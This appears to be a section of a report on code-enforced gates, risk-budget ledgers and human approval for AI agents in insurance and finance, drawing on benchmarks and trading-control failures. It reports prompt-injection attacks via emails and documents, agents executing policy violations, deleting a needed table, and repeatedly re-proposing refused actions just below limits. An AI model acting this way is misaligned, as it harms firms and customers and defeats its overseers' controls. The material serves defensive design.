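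*LEANGUARD* proves that its gate runs no tool call that its policy forbids, provided that every consequential call passes through the gate and the facts the gate uses match the real state of the firm's systems. The credentials satisfy the first condition. For the second, the gate reads the facts directly from the firm's systems and never relies on the agent's claims about them. It doesn't accept text returned by a tool as evidence either, so an email claiming that the customer has approved a payment doesn't count as an approval. Each approval applies to one exact action in one state of the records and can be used only once.

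A gate on tool calls doesn't control what the agent writes. *LEANGUARD* also covers attacks whose harm lies in the agent's reply. These succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it. For an insurer, telling a customer that a flood is covered can do damage even if no payment follows. The insurer could treat such statements as actions, for example by letting the agent send a confirmation of cover only through the gate.

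### Instructions, a second model or code

A firm can put a rule in the agent's instructions, have a second model judge each proposal, or enforce the rule with ordinary code. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two in simulated business systems with rules such as transfer limits and dual approval. In every test case that violated a rule, the agent was allowed to use the tool, but the amount, the record or the circumstances broke the rule.

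Yu and colleagues compared instructions with code on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In their system, a language model drafts the rules once, and ordinary software repairs or discards the ones that can't work. The resulting gate allows or blocks each tool call without using a language model.

| Enforcer | Test | Violations that took effect | Legitimate work |
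|---|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy) | Shang and colleagues | 98.5% of violating episodes | No refusals |
| Instructions to Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | 14.8% | Refuses 8.8% of requests |
| GPT-6-luna as judge | Same | 16.6% | Blocks 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Same | 10.5% | Blocks 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained as a judge | Same | 8.2% | Blocks 7.5% |
| Instructions to Gemma 4 26B | Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% of changes to records | Completes 39.2% of tasks |
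| Code, same agent | Same | 2.6% | Completes 47.6% |
| Instructions to Gemma 4 26B | Yu and colleagues, shop | 30.8% of changes to records | Completes 52.4% of tasks |
| Code, same agent | Same | 6.9% | Completes 50.2% |

The percentages can be compared only within each test, because the tasks and denominators differ. Instructions help, but Claude Sonnet 5 still executed a violation in about one in seven of the episodes meant to provoke one. In *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested how models plan responses to cyber attacks, models from different providers broke the same written policy at different rates. After a deterministic check, the rates fell towards zero for all of them.

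A judge model can do worse than an agent that has simply read the policy. GPT-6-luna let through more violations than that agent and blocked more legitimate requests. The judges' task was harder in one respect, because they assessed proposals from an agent that didn't know the policy. Using both instructions and a judge should work better than using either alone, unless both models misread the rule in the same way. The test contains only cases on which an executable check reached a definite verdict, so it provides little evidence about open standards such as fair value, for which a judge would be most useful.

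The gate worked best on rules that code could express, and most of the violations it missed came from gaps in the compiled rules. In the shop, 21 of the 40 violations that passed the gate broke two clauses that those rules didn't contain. The size of the airline improvement depends partly on how one reads a clause about customer confirmation. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%. The gated airline agent made about a third as many changes (116 against 353) but completed at least as many tasks. The increase in completed tasks shown in the table is not statistically significant.

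Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so their figures are more informative than the perfect score in *LEANGUARD*. In that paper, agents without the gate executed at least 33 forbidden calls and agents with it executed none, but the same rules both blocked and counted the calls, so any gate without a programming error would show zero violations.

In an audit, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 changes to records, and it disagreed with their hand-written rule checker on 77 of them. In 30 cases the model was wrong about a fact that the transcript settled, such as when it treated future flights as already flown. The checker was wrong in three cases. Another 43 disagreements were about what the policy meant, which neither code nor a second model can decide for the firm.

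### What the gate costs

A deterministic check can still be consistently wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand for the airline tasks and audited each one separately. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 5% of another gate's were. The cancellation gate was valuable because 78% of the failures they saw without gates produced no error message. The airline's software would cancel a ticket that the policy protected, and nothing in the record of the run looked unusual. With all four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, almost entirely because of the cancellation gate.

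A correct rule can also block legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues tested a banking gate that allowed payments only to accounts the customer had named or paid before. Hidden instructions in documents the agent read achieved the attacker's goal 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. But the gate also blocked a customer's request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, and by up to 76 percentage points in other areas. An insurer paying a builder's invoice for the first time would have the same problem. It could have a person verify each new account once, after which the gate would allow payments to it.

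A low attack success rate can be misleading if the agent also fails at legitimate tasks. In the most restrictive configuration tested in *LEANGUARD*, agents had permission to read but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Checks written in code add less delay than checks by a language model. The gate in *NOMOS* decides in microseconds, and *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports less than a millisecond per call for its deterministic check. Yu and colleagues' rebuilt version of an earlier system, which uses a language model as judge, lengthened the average run by 74%. None of these measurements includes a capital calculation.

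Refusals also slow the agent down, because it has to find another way to do its job. In *AgentLTL* (2026), warnings led to about six extra tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about ten for Gemma 4 26B. Useful explanations reduce this extra work. In *LEANGUARD*, telling the agent which rule had failed and what was missing reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%.

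The firm also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed if a gate crashes, which avoids false refusals, while *LEANGUARD* blocks it. Blocking is the better choice for a payment or a treaty, as it is when a test returns "cannot tell".

### Seven classes and a safe default

The gates described so far mostly check one call at a time. Chen's Actuarial Action Interface also tracks the risk used by earlier actions. It assigns each action a risk value and subtracts that value from a fixed risk budget. It blocks any action whose risk value exceeds the remaining budget.

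Before pricing an action, the gate assigns it to one of seven classes. Each class has a safe default, a less committal action that records what the agent tried to do.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Low monetary | Issue a coupon within a fixed cap | The action itself |
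| Modifying write | Change an address | Record the change without applying it |
| Destructive | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| High monetary | Pay a refund above the cap | Draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | File a compliance report | Refer it to a person and pause |

An action's class depends on its effects, not on the tool's name. Any action that binds an outside party is an external commitment, even if it also moves money, because the firm can't reverse it alone. Accepting a treaty would always fall into this class. The firm sets the monetary cap and the safe defaults in advance. The cap doesn't grow with the risk budget, so a large refund can't be classified as small because the budget is large.

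### Quote, bind and commit

An action with consequences passes through three phases. In the **quote** phase, the gate translates the proposal into a standard form, checks its preconditions, finds the safe default and calculates a price. Nothing outside the gate changes yet. The price compares the risk of the action with the risk of the safe default:

c(a) = ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

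The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. The gate then adds a margin for estimation error, and the total is the action's reserve, c̄. If a proposal is ambiguous, the gate calculates the reserve for up to five plausible readings and uses the highest. It doesn't prompt the model for clarification, because the gate's decision would then depend on another model response.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) supplies the mathematics. Its standard formula for pricing a loss L is ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)], where a larger γ gives more weight to severe losses. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of losing €1,000 and its safe default can't lose anything. The expected loss is €10, but the price is €17 if γ is 0.001 and €181 if γ is 0.005. Someone at the firm has to choose γ, and that choice can change the price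 tenfold even if the probabilities are correct.

In the **bind** phase, the gate compares the reserve with the remaining budget in a shared ledger. If the reserve fits, the gate deducts it and issues a token, a signed permission for this one action. If it doesn't fit, the gate carries out the safe default or passes the case to a person. The comparison and deduction are a single step that no other request can interrupt. If two agents ask at the same moment, the ledger handles one request first, and the second can draw only on what is left. The two agents that each accepted a treaty based on the morning's figures lacked this protection.

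In the **commit** phase, a separate program checks the token and carries out the action. The token records the exact action, the version of the rules, the relevant state of the firm's systems, a maximum price and an expiry time. If something relevant has changed since the quote, the program rejects the token, and the gate must quote again or use the safe default.

If a payment service doesn't respond, the money may or may not have left. *LEANGUARD* therefore records the permission as used before the call goes out. If the outcome is unknown, the gate keeps the amount reserved and doesn't retry automatically. This prevents the firm from paying twice, though the customer may have to wait while someone checks whether the payment went through.

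The ledger also has to add up small payments, because a single one within the cap costs nothing. Chen adds up all payments to the same customer within a time window and prices the total E at

Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0)

A single $500 refund needs a reserve of 1.5 × 450 = 675. For ten coupons of $50, the first needs no reserve and each of the other nine adds 75, which also makes 675. The totals match in general because each payment adds the difference between Φ after it and Φ before it, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. The gate calculates the reserve for a whole group of related payments before it releases any of them. This works only if the ledger links the payments to each other, so it must also link related companies, accounts and agents.

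### The reserve bound

The budget is meant to cap the total loss from everything the agent does. Let B₀ be the budget at the start, Lₛ the extra loss from action s compared with its safe default, and c̄ₛ its reserve. The proof has three steps:

1. The gate sets each reserve high enough that Pr(Lₛ > c̄ₛ) ≤ αₛ, where the small probabilities αₛ add up to no more than α.
2. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. The probability that any loss exceeds its reserve is therefore at most Σαₛ, and so at most α.
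3. With a probability of at least 1 − α, every loss stays within its reserve. The total loss is then no greater than the total of the reserves, and the ledger keeps that total at or below B₀.

The proof doesn't require the losses to be independent, which is useful in insurance because one storm can cause losses on many contracts at once. The hard part is the first step, which requires knowing how large a reserve must be to fail so rarely.

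Suppose a firm wants a total error probability of 5% over 1,000 actions. An equal split leaves 0.005% for each, or one failure in 20,000. One way to set the margin is conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The firm collects n past cases, works out by how much the actual loss exceeded the estimate in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at position k, where

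k = (n + 1)(1 − αₛ), rounded up

The list has only n entries, so k can't be larger than n. That requires n ≥ 1/αₛ − 1, which is 19,999 cases for an αₛ of 0.00005. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error in the record. With fewer, the method gives no finite margin, and the gate has to block every action that needs one. A single action at 5% would need only 19 cases.

A household insurer can collect 20,000 small claims quickly, but a reinsurer that writes 400 treaties a year would need 50 years, and the treaties from the early years would be a poor guide to today's. Assuming independence would only reduce the requirement to 19,496 cases. A shorter list of actions also reduces it, as does a statistical model of the tail, but the model adds an assumption that may be wrong. Some actions need no calibration because the contract caps the loss. For example, a treaty for €20 million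 of cover can't cost more than €20 million in claims. Reserving the full amount is safe, but it uses up the budget quickly.

Conformal prediction also assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent that responds to the gate can break this assumption. If the gate underprices coastal property, for example, an agent looking for business that passes will propose more of it, and the new cases will be worse than the old ones. Chen acknowledges the problem and points to methods that adapt during use, but doesn't prove a general result for this situation. The proof of the bound therefore still depends on exchangeability, which hasn't been tested. Chen also leaves for future work a test of whether losses exceed their reserves as rarely as the bound requires.

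### What the budget bought

Chen's refund simulator has five customer-service scenarios, including a routine return, a suspicious refund and a request to delete an account. It penalizes both wrongful refunds and refusals of legitimate requests, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would score best. Authority is the weighted share of the agent's actions that the system allows.

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
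|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | $302 |
| Static cap on each action | 0.747 | $287 |
| Gate, budget of 200 | 0.40 | $42 |
| Gate, budget of 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Gate, budget of 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Gate, budget of 1,000 | 1.00 | $302 |

At a budget of 700, the gate releases slightly more authority than the static cap at about half the loss. This is the best evidence in the paper that pricing actions can beat a simple threshold. That evidence is limited because the losses come from a model that Chen designed, and the paper compares a range of budgets with only one cap. A better-chosen cap might close some of the gap. At a budget of 1,000, the gate no longer prevents anything.

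The database test shows this dependence on the budget more clearly. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three models proposed changes to a database, then replayed the same proposals through the gate with different budgets. No run executed a destructive action at any tested budget up to 6,250. At 6,500, 53.3% of the runs did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. Chen describes this loss as matching the loss without a gate, but the three models' losses without a gate average about $1,075, so the gate still prevented roughly 12% of the loss.

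The jump occurs because deleting a table needs a reserve of about 6,400. A budget below that amount works like a ban on deletion, while a larger one lets the agent delete the table by using up part of the budget. In recorded runs of an airline agent, a measure of potential loss similarly rose from 24.9 to 356.0 when the budget increased from 500 to 750, because the larger budget covered flight bookings. A loss budget thus has the same weakness as the penalties in the previous section, and a prohibition still needs a hard rule in the gate.

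A budget can also be too low, and one that suits one task may be useless for another. The gate released half of the agent's authority at a budget of 289 in the refund simulator, but only at 1,014 in the airline runs.

### Proposals after a refusal

Chen also connected three models to a live test database and ran each of two tasks five times per model in each setting. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up old rows. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs, one of which included a failed model call. This was predictable because the harmful actions needed reserves of more than 5,000. The result confirms that the gate worked as designed, but not that the reserves were accurate.

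The models differed more in what they did after the first refusal. The table gives the average number of further proposals that needed a reserve, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Retiring the table | Cleaning up old rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 (1.0 to 1.8) | 2.0 (2.0 to 2.0) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.2) |

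These figures don't support a general ranking, because there were only five runs each and the most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. Persistence isn't necessarily bad, because the measure counts a reasonable smaller proposal the same as a repeat of the refused one. *AgentLTL*, which counts only repetitions, reports that after warnings about the order or number of steps, models made the same call again on the next turn in fewer than 1.1% of cases. For an insurer, the useful warning sign would be a series of nearly identical proposals, particularly if each one falls just below a limit.

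When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, the gate allowed deletion of the needed table, so the outcome again depended on the model. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two and never proposed the deletion in the other three.

### A solvency limit in the ledger

Chen did not test an insurer's balance sheet, and a loss budget is different from a capital requirement. The ledger could still enforce a solvency floor if the firm replaced Φ with its solvency capital requirement (SCR). The ledger would then charge each treaty the amount by which it changes the SCR, taking into account everything already reserved.

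For the insurer with own funds of 150 and a floor of 130%, the SCR can rise from 111.4 to 115.4, so the ledger starts with 4.0. The first treaty adds 3.4 to the SCR and leaves 0.6. The second would add 3.5, because the firm now has more non-life risk, so the gate blocks it. One treaty of twice the size would add the same 6.9 as the two together, so the total does not depend on how the broker divides the business.

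Two parts of Chen's design would have to change. In Chen's ledger, an action that reduces risk uses none of the budget but doesn't restore any either. An insurer that buys reinsurance gains headroom, so the ledger should recalculate the SCR once the cover is in force. Chen's budget also falls only when the agent acts, whereas an insurer's headroom also shrinks when markets fall. If own funds drop from 150 to 145 after the gate has approved the first treaty, the SCR can rise by only 0.2. The token should then fail at the commit phase, as long as the acceptance hasn't yet gone to the broker.

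## Limits on automated trading and delegated underwriting as precedents

Gates for AI agents are new, but US brokers have had to put similar controls between their trading systems and the stock exchange since 2011. Insurers face the same problem when they let outside firms sign policies in their name. In both cases, written limits have often been weaker than they looked.

### What the trading rules require

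The Securities and Exchange Commission issued the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. These brokers must have controls that stop orders from taking a customer's combined total, or the broker's own, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They also need controls that stop likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders and orders with an extreme price or size. The controls must be "reasonably designed", so a broker can comply and still let a bad order through. The broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

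Paragraph (d) of the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, but only if the client is better placed to apply them and isn't trading for its own account. The exception does not cover the credit and capital thresholds.

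The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which sets technical standards under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services. Article 15 requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximum values and volumes for single orders. It also limits the number of messages a firm may send and requires a throttle that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee restarts it. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it, even if no one has traded against it. The ledger in the previous section treats approved treaties the same way.

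A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the case, and a designated person must authorise it. When clients trade through the firm's connection, their orders must pass through the firm's own controls, and only the firm may set or change the limits.

Article 12 requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. The function can't reverse a completed trade. A separate article requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor the trading, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

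Recent changes have come mainly through guidance. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, published a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in February. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* describes the briefing as non-binding. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of the order, other than for routing or post-trade processing, even when a person is involved. On that reading, an AI agent that chooses the size of an order would bring the trade under these rules even if a person submits the order.

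Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU. The official copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, Article 15*, up to date with all known changes in June 2026, still contains these controls. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still finds failings under the 2010 rule. The 2026 edition of its *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable capital thresholds, order types that firms had excluded from their price controls, and brokers that let an exchange set their thresholds without their involvement.

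### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault left it with positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In the days before the failure, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. On that server, the setting meant to activate the new code instead activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected its counter and nobody had retested the function, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.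 Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of another $3.15 billion.

The firm had several limits and checks, but none stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected | It had no link to order entry |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored outstanding orders |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% from the market | It did not apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
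| Checks on customer orders | They came before the router, where the fault was |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after execution, without the limits, and lagged in heavy trading |

The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At the average pace, they would have passed the limit in about one second. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, but a person watching a screen can't react fast enough to enforce such a limit.

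A cap on the size of each order would not have helped much either, because the average execution was only about 100 shares. Knight needed a running total that could block the next order, or a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such automatic stops were feasible, since one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they exceeded a limit on profit and loss.

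Knight also had no written procedures for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup's London desk, May 2022

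Citigroup had both limits that blocked orders and warnings that a trader could dismiss. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order form's field for the number of index units instead of the field for value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the firm's systems handled it.

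| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | – | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while trading was under way | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

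The firm sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which helped limit the damage. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after the algorithm started. One monitoring team emailed an alert 20 minutes after the cancellation.

Before the order went out, the system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. A second window then showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

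The system also had a soft limit of $100 million on whole baskets. The order triggered it, but the warning showed only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. The trader could dismiss this "cannot tell" result like any other warning. The software filled the same data gap with a price of −1, so the field the trader used to check the order showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

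The error reflected weak controls as well as any carelessness by the trader. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar warning in another incident and explained that such warnings appeared frequently. Internal auditors had reported that year that nobody was monitoring overrides. A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped the whole order, however the window looked. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The two regulators fined the firm almost £62 million in total.

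Limits also weaken when people can change them without much scrutiny. In March 2020, Citigroup raised a threshold for suspending orders from a 5% price move to 15% because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it again before the error. On another system, traders changed a maximum-size control about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval.

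A control can also be switched off by accident. In 2021, the firm switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug switched off the control against duplicate orders as well. The router later generated more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 per second, until the exchange noticed. The firm's own monitoring produced no alerts because the control that would have sent them was off.

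### Delegated underwriting

Many insurers let outside firms accept risks on their behalf. Such a firm is usually called a managing general agent or, at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, a coverholder. A contract known as a binding authority sets out which risks the firm may accept.

Suppose an insurer lets an agency insure shops in Britain. The contract limits the sum insured to £2 million per shop and the total premium to £5 million a year, and it excludes restaurants. The agency must refer anything outside these limits to the insurer. It also sends the insurer regular lists, called bordereaux, of the policies it has sold, and auditors occasionally read a sample of its files.

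If the agency's software refuses to issue a policy for £3 million, the insurer never takes on that risk. If the limit is only in the contract, the insurer may not find the policy until next month's list or next year's audit, and the insured shop may have burnt down by then. The insurer often has to pay anyway, because the law can hold it to a policy that its agent appeared to have the authority to issue. It can try to recover the money from the agency, but the agency may be unable to pay.

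| Limit | Check when the agency binds cover | Check at an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum insured | Blocks a policy above £2 million | Finds the policy after cover has started |
| Territory | Blocks an address outside Britain | Finds the policy after cover has started |
| Total premium | Works if all the agency's offices share one running total | Shows by how much the agency overshot |
| Class of business | Relies on the description the agency entered | Can find the restaurant recorded as a shop |

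Sample audits also miss many breaches. If 60 of 3,000 policies break a limit and the auditor reads 50 files chosen at random, there is about a 36% chance of finding none of them. Software can check the sum insured on every policy, so auditors should spend their time checking the class of business, which requires someone to read the file.

A cap on premium lets an agency that underprices take on more risk. With an average premium of £1,000, the agency can insure 5,000 shops before it reaches £5 million, but at £500 it can insure 10,000. The insurer also needs a cap on the total sum insured, preferably by area, because one flood can damage a whole town.

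### What carries over to AI agents

Under the trading rules, the firm responsible for the orders controls the limits. By the same logic, neither an AI agent nor the team whose results depend on its volume of business should be able to change the gate's limits, and nor should a vendor that supplies both the agent and the gate. The insurer can buy the software, but it should set the thresholds itself and know how the software applies them. Each temporary increase in a limit needs an expiry date, which would have ended Citigroup's pandemic setting automatically.

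The kill function used in automated trading carries over only partly to reinsurance. Revoking the agent's access stops new acceptances at once, but the treaties it has already accepted stay in force. A trading firm can usually sell unwanted shares in the market, even if at a loss, whereas a reinsurer has to find someone willing to take over the risk. Claims also continue to arrive after the shutdown, so people must be ready to handle them.

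The biggest difference is the data that the limits use. A share order has a few numerical fields and a market price to compare them with. Even so, Citigroup's trader entered the right number in the wrong field. An agent has many more chances to make this kind of mistake with a treaty, because the numbers depend on the wording. Suppose the windstorm treaty for €20 million contains a reinstatement clause, which renews the cover after a first storm has used it up. The reinsurer could then lose €40 million in a year, but an agent that overlooks the clause would enter only €20 million. A price collar is also harder to build, because treaties have no exchange price. The firm has to compare the premium with its own model's estimate, which may rely on the same misreading.

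A reinsurer has more time than a stock trader. A broker can usually wait a few minutes while a second system independently extracts the main terms from the wording. If the two sets of terms differ, the gate puts the treaty on hold.

Delegated underwriting is a closer precedent than automated trading because an agency, like an AI agent, has to read documents and use judgement. But an insurer can discipline an agency by withdrawing its commission, ending its contract or suing it. These penalties don't work on an AI agent, which has no money or licence to lose, and the insurer can recover a loss from the vendor only if the law or its contract with the vendor allows it. Limits enforced before the decision therefore matter even more for an AI agent.

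Even a perfect limit on claim payments doesn't settle the main question, which is whether the policy covers the damage. A gate can stop an agent from paying more than £10,000 for a damaged roof, but coverage may depend on whether a storm or years of wear caused the damage. If the agent records the cause as a storm, it has in effect decided that the policy covers the damage, and a gate that checks only the amount won't catch a mistake about the cause.

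## Human approval, override and responsibility

When software can't determine whether a storm or years of wear damaged a roof, a claims handler has to decide. Firms often call such arrangements "human override", a phrase that covers four powers: stopping the agent, approving one action, waiving a limit once, and changing the limit. Different people should hold these powers, so that a claims handler who can approve a payment can't also raise the payment limit.

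### Stopping, approving, waiving and changing

| Power | Who should hold it | What they must see | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Anyone who supervises it, and the risk function | What the agent is doing and which obligations are open | When a designated person restarts the agent |
| Approve one action | Someone with authority for that type and size of decision | The exact action, the source documents and the reason for escalation | After one use, or when the facts change |
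| Waive a limit once | The risk function, with a second person | The limit, the excess and all other waivers in force | With that action, or at a fixed time |
| Change the limit | The board or committee that set it | The effect on past decisions and on the whole portfolio | On a review date, or automatically if the change is temporary |

It should be easy to stop the agent, because a needless stop usually costs less than a bad treaty. Staff should be able to stop it before they know what is wrong, but whoever restarts it must know. If the agent pays claims, a complete stop can hurt customers, so the firm needs a second setting that blocks new commitments while staff take over the claims. Whoever stops the agent should also see its open quotes, since a broker may still be able to accept one.

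An approved action must still meet every other condition. If an underwriter approves the windstorm treaty and another agent then uses up the headroom, the gate should still block the acceptance. Letting approved actions skip the gate would let every underwriter waive the solvency limit. The underwriter also needs to see the relevant treaty clause next to the number the agent took from it, because someone who sees only the agent's summary cannot tell whether the agent missed a reinstatement clause.

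A waiver should replace the limit with another number. The reinsurer in the first section has an internal floor of 145%, and a second windstorm treaty would take its solvency ratio to about 141.5%. The chief risk officer might accept this because new capital arrives next week. The waiver then sets a floor of 141% for this one treaty, and the gate keeps checking. If the agent has added a zero to the amount, the ratio falls to about 113% and the gate still rejects the treaty, which would have gone through if the waiver had switched the check off. Whoever grants waivers must also see the others in force, because five small ones can amount to a new limit that no board approved.

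Changing a limit affects every later decision. Before lowering the floor from 145% to 140%, the board should see which previously blocked proposals would have passed at 140%. Developers install the new number but have no say in choosing it.

### What no employee can waive

A firm can waive only the limits it set itself. Even a chief executive can't waive the bans on sanctioned payments, insider trading and, in the EU, premiums that differ by sex. The board can't waive the SCR either, and only the supervisor can extend the time for restoring compliance. The gate should not offer a waiver button for any of these rules.

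An employee can still correct a fact. Suppose the sanctions test stops a payment because a customer has the same name as a listed person. A compliance officer can record the date of birth and passport number that distinguish the two people, and the test passes under the ordinary rule. On a badly designed screen, this correction looks the same as a waiver. The software should ask for the evidence and run the test again, and should never accept a click on "proceed" alone.

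Some laws require a person to take part in decisions. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer approve whatever the score suggests.

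### When the agent has to ask

The simplest trigger for approval is an amount. A rule that sends payments above €10,000 to a person is easy to understand, and software can apply it without a model. But the amount is a weak indicator of risk. A €12,000 payment to a hospital the insurer has paid for years is probably safer than a €3,000 payment to a bank account first seen in an email this morning.

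For capital, remaining headroom is a better basis for escalation than the size of the action. A treaty that adds 4 to non-life risk uses 85% of the headroom of 4.7 in the earlier example, but would use 10% of a headroom of 40. A rule that escalates any action using more than a quarter of the remaining headroom therefore becomes stricter as the insurer approaches its limit. While the underwriter decides, the ledger has to reserve the 4, or another agent may take it. That reservation blocks nearly all other business, so the request needs a deadline.

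Irreversible actions also need human approval, even when the amount is small. An insurer can reissue a letter with a wrong date, but it can't easily take back a payment sent to a stranger's account or an admission of liability in a lawsuit. Chen's seven action classes already sort actions partly by whether they can be reversed, and external commitments go to a person by default.

Novelty is harder to measure. Useful signs include a first contract with a broker, a clause that doesn't appear in any earlier treaty, and a type of building the firm has insured fewer than a dozen of. Software outside the agent should look for these signs, because an agent may treat an unfamiliar case like a familiar one. A change to the agent also counts as novelty. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns that agents' actions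 and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. After such a change, a firm could lower its approval threshold for a few weeks, until it has seen enough decisions from the new version.

The last trigger for human approval is a check that returns "cannot tell". Once software or a clerk has filled any gaps in the data, the remaining cases need a judgement. The request should state the question to decide, such as whether the improvement plan counts as executed when half the capital has arrived. A lawyer can answer that, but would have to work out the question first if the request offered only "approve or reject".

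### Forty reviewers, or sixty

In Dong's reinsurance experiment, the full group of agents called on a person for 18% of treaties. For a reinsurer that writes 400 treaties a year, that is 72 reviews, and one experienced underwriter could spend a whole day on each. The same rate would be a serious problem for a claims or payments department that makes 10,000 decisions a day, because it would produce 1,800 reviews daily. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 300 hours, enough to occupy 40 full-time reviewers working seven and a half hours a day.

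Forty reviewers are too few in practice, because with no spare time they would never clear the backlog that builds up in busy hours. If reviewers are occupied for 80% of the day, the department needs 50 at work. If each is away for eight weeks of the year for holidays, illness and training, it has to employ about 59.

Faster reviews would require fewer reviewers. At two minutes per case, eight fully occupied people could do the work, but each would decide 225 cases a day. Nobody can read a claim file in two minutes, so the firm would mostly be paying people to decide cases without fully reading the files.

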